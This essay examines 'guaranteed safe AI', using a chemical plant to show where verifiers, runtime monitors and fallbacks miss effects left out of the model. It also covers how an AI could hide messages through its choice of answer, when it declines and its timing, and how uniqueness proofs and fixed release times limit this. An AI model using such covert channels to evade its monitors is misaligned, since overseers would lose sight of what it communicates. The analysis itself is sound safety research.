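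Some supporters of guaranteed safe AI compare it to a slice of Swiss cheese, one of several layers whose holes are in different places. If a verifier, a monitor and a fallback each independently let through one dangerous plan in ten, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But if engineers derive all three from the same model, which omits vibration, a plan that is dangerous because of vibration may get past every layer.

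### Quantities that nobody measures

ModelPlex measures the variables that change in the model, which in the plant are the temperature, the rate f and the time. It does not measure vibration, so it can detect vibration only through its effects on those variables.

Monitoring works well for the jammed valve. The temperature rises 4 degrees more than it should, the condition on T⁺ fails, and the monitor raises the alarm within about a minute. The fallback may fail too if it depends on the same valve.

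*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) covers variables that are in the model but that no sensor measures exactly. Its monitors infer these variables indirectly from how other variables change over time. If the plant's model included vibration and how much it slows cooling, a monitor could roughly estimate the vibration's strength from a run of warm readings, whereas without vibration in the model it could detect only that something was wrong.

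A fallback can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but a physical deviation shows up only in measurements taken after it has begun. For that case, *ModelPlex* proves that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken over when the deviation started. The prediction monitor is meant to make up for the delay, but it needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. The paper states that safety guarantees are impossible without such a limit.

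If vibration changes the temperature by less than the allowance of 1 degree a minute, the monitor does not react, but it doesn't need to, because the proof already covers changes of that size. The weld is harder to guard against, because every reading is normal while the metal weakens. The readings may stay normal even after it cracks, since the plant has no sensor for leaks.

A monitor of this kind also cannot detect side channels, because it checks one run at a time and noninterference is a property of pairs of runs.

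Operators can put sensors on things that are not in the model. A microphone on the pipes could trigger an alarm whenever the plant sounds unusual, even if nobody knows what the sound means. This is probably the best defence against the cracked weld, but it causes false alarms. If 1,000 sensors each take a reading every minute, and one reading in a million is a false alarm, the plant will have about 1.4 false alarms a day. Each would start the fallback, and operators would soon be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

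### Does monitoring concede the point?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He takes the plans for monitors as a sign that even the supporters do not believe in their proofs.

The theorem's guarantee depends on the plant behaving like the model, and the monitor tests whether it does, so wanting a monitor is consistent with believing the theorem. Mitsch and Platzer wrote in 2016 that once a system no longer fits its model, "all bets are off".

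His objection to the word "guaranteed" is stronger. The owner of a plant with a safety guarantee would not expect the guarantee to lapse because of a shaking pipe. One supporter of the approach remarked that the name is a misnomer if the approach is only one layer among several. Ammann says she does not consider it a cure for every risk from AI.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach vaporware, meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. A supporter replied that the founding paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA would test the approach. Ammann's programme has since cancelled the strand that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, though not because it had failed a test. The approach has mostly not been tested in open environments, and Hatfield-Dodds's challenge to produce a demonstration remains unmet.

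### Shorter horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting an AI operate only for a limited time, after which it must either pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. This can make bounds usable even when they are too wide for long plans. With the allowance of 6 degrees a minute, the verifier could still approve half an hour's operation from 120 °C. The unknown influences would usually be much weaker than that, so the temperature would be back at 120 °C or below by the end, and the verifier could approve another half hour.

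Ammann points out that the simplex design requires even less prediction. The verifier only has to show that the backup controller could still recover after the next step or two, not that the AI's plan is safe forever.

Verifying a short period at a time doesn't help much against slow damage. If a weld cracks after 400 hours at a bad pump speed, the verifier approves 800 half-hour periods in a row and is wrong about the last one. The model has no variable for wear, so each proof assumes the pipes are as sound as on the first day. Weekly weld inspections would provide information that repeated proofs can't.

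The plant also needs a safe mode, and shutting down is not always safe. A self-driving car cannot simply switch off its controller on a motorway, and a reaction vessel may need cooling for hours after the ingredients stop flowing.

### Well-understood domains

Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields that scientists understand well and where small disturbances do not quickly grow into large ones. She counts electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes among these. She excludes tasks that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers of people, and she does not think the approach is promising for chatbots. Her programme expected its first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

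This restriction removes many of the hardest examples, including most of those in Andrew Dickson's critique. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Another critic asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI systems only where they could formally verify the results.

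Ammann replies in her essay that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of ground, and that securing critical infrastructure would by itself make disasters less likely. Both points seem right, but narrow systems can affect one another in ways that none of their models include. For example, the speed of an ordinary electric pump depends on the frequency of its power supply. If a second AI runs the grid and lets the frequency drift within limits that are safe for the grid, the plant's pump may run at a speed that makes the pipes shake, even if each AI has a valid proof about its own system.

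Engineers may also leave out effects they know about. Vibration is a textbook hazard, but the plant's engineers might still omit it to keep the proof manageable, as the people who verified Prosper omitted the cache.

### Limits on what an answer can carry

An AI that can choose among many acceptable plans can hide a message in its choice. Ammann proposes to prevent this by requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then either give the one right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most

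log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

In the plant, the operators might ask for the cheapest schedule that meets the specification, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that only one schedule qualifies. An AI asked for a schedule every day could still send 365 bits a year, or about 45 characters, by choosing when to decline. Where it is too hard to prove that only one schedule qualifies, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. If at most eight schedules are acceptable, each choice carries no more than 3 bits.

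The calculation counts only the information in the answer itself. If the AI also controls when it answers, and an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the timing carries another 10 bits. To prevent this, the operators would have to release every answer at a fixed time, much as time protection pads the switch between security domains.

Requiring a unique answer may also make accidental harm more likely. The cheapest schedule in the model is the one an unlimited search would find, and the harder an AI searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that works badly because of something the model leaves out. If running the pump at a bad speed saves a little money, the AI has to propose that or nothing. The operators could instead ask for the safe schedule closest to last year's. That answer can also be unique, and it would keep the pump near speeds that people have tried, but it would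 save less money.

### Limits on the AI's abilities

Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that are "not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles in silico", that is, by computation alone. No world model could include physics that only the AI knows. The systems may still be capable enough to manipulate people or to spread from computer to computer by themselves.

This exclusion is sensible, but it covers very little of what has gone wrong so far. Rowhammer and Hertzbleed involve no new physical principles, and Thompson's circuits evolved without any knowledge of physics. In each case, as with the pump and the weld, people had left out known physics or had not noticed that it mattered. An AI well below Ammann's limit could exploit such effects or cause harm through them by accident. It is also unclear how anyone would find out that an AI had passed the limit before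 it used the ability.

### Searching for omissions

All these safeguards work much better once somebody has identified the missing cause. If the engineers know about vibration, they can add a variable, a sensor or a rubber mount. Ammann hopes that AI will help people find such gaps. An AI assistant could suggest changes to a model, or derive consequences likely to surprise the person who wrote it. For the plant, it might point out that the model implies nothing can escape even if the pump runs at full speed for ten years, and ask whether the engineers believe that. AI could also collect possible causes from the scientific literature.

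She does not want AI to take over the modelling completely, because its mistakes or deliberate omissions would then enter the model unnoticed. People should be able to read and check everything.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 about how well this would work. Automated testing has had the best results in finding omitted effects. In 2025, Oleksenko and colleagues' random test programs exposed four new leaks in processors, and in 2026, tests of the verified library lean-zip revealed an overflow in supporting code that the proof relied on but did not cover. In both cases, a computer could run huge numbers of tests and detect failures automatically. By contrast, the language models in Aguilar Martín's tests could not work out the missing rule of a small game.

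Suggesting a hazard is different from inferring one, though. A language model's training data includes text about vibrating pipes, so it would very probably mention them if an engineer asked what could make a weld fail. It would have been much less likely to suggest Rowhammer in 2009, when nobody had published anything about attacks of that kind.

The method used on processors could in principle work on a plant. The engineers would repeat the same valve settings from the same starting temperature, record everything they could, including sound and power use, and look for differences between runs that the model does not explain. But they can run a huge number of short tests on a chip, starting each from nearly the same state. On a plant they might manage a few dozen, with the equipment a little more worn each time, and a test that reached the dangerous pump speed might crack the weld.

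People can also try to estimate how many hazards they have missed, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that two teams independently list the plant's hazards. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 per cent, so its 20 hazards are probably about 80 per cent of the total, which suggests

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

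Together the two teams have found 23 hazards, 12 of them in common, so about two are still missing. This estimate will be too low if the teams tend to think of the same hazards, which is likely if both rely on the same AI model. If they had 14 hazards in common instead of 12, they would have found 21 in total and the estimate would also be about 21, so none would appear to be missing even if both lists left out vibration.
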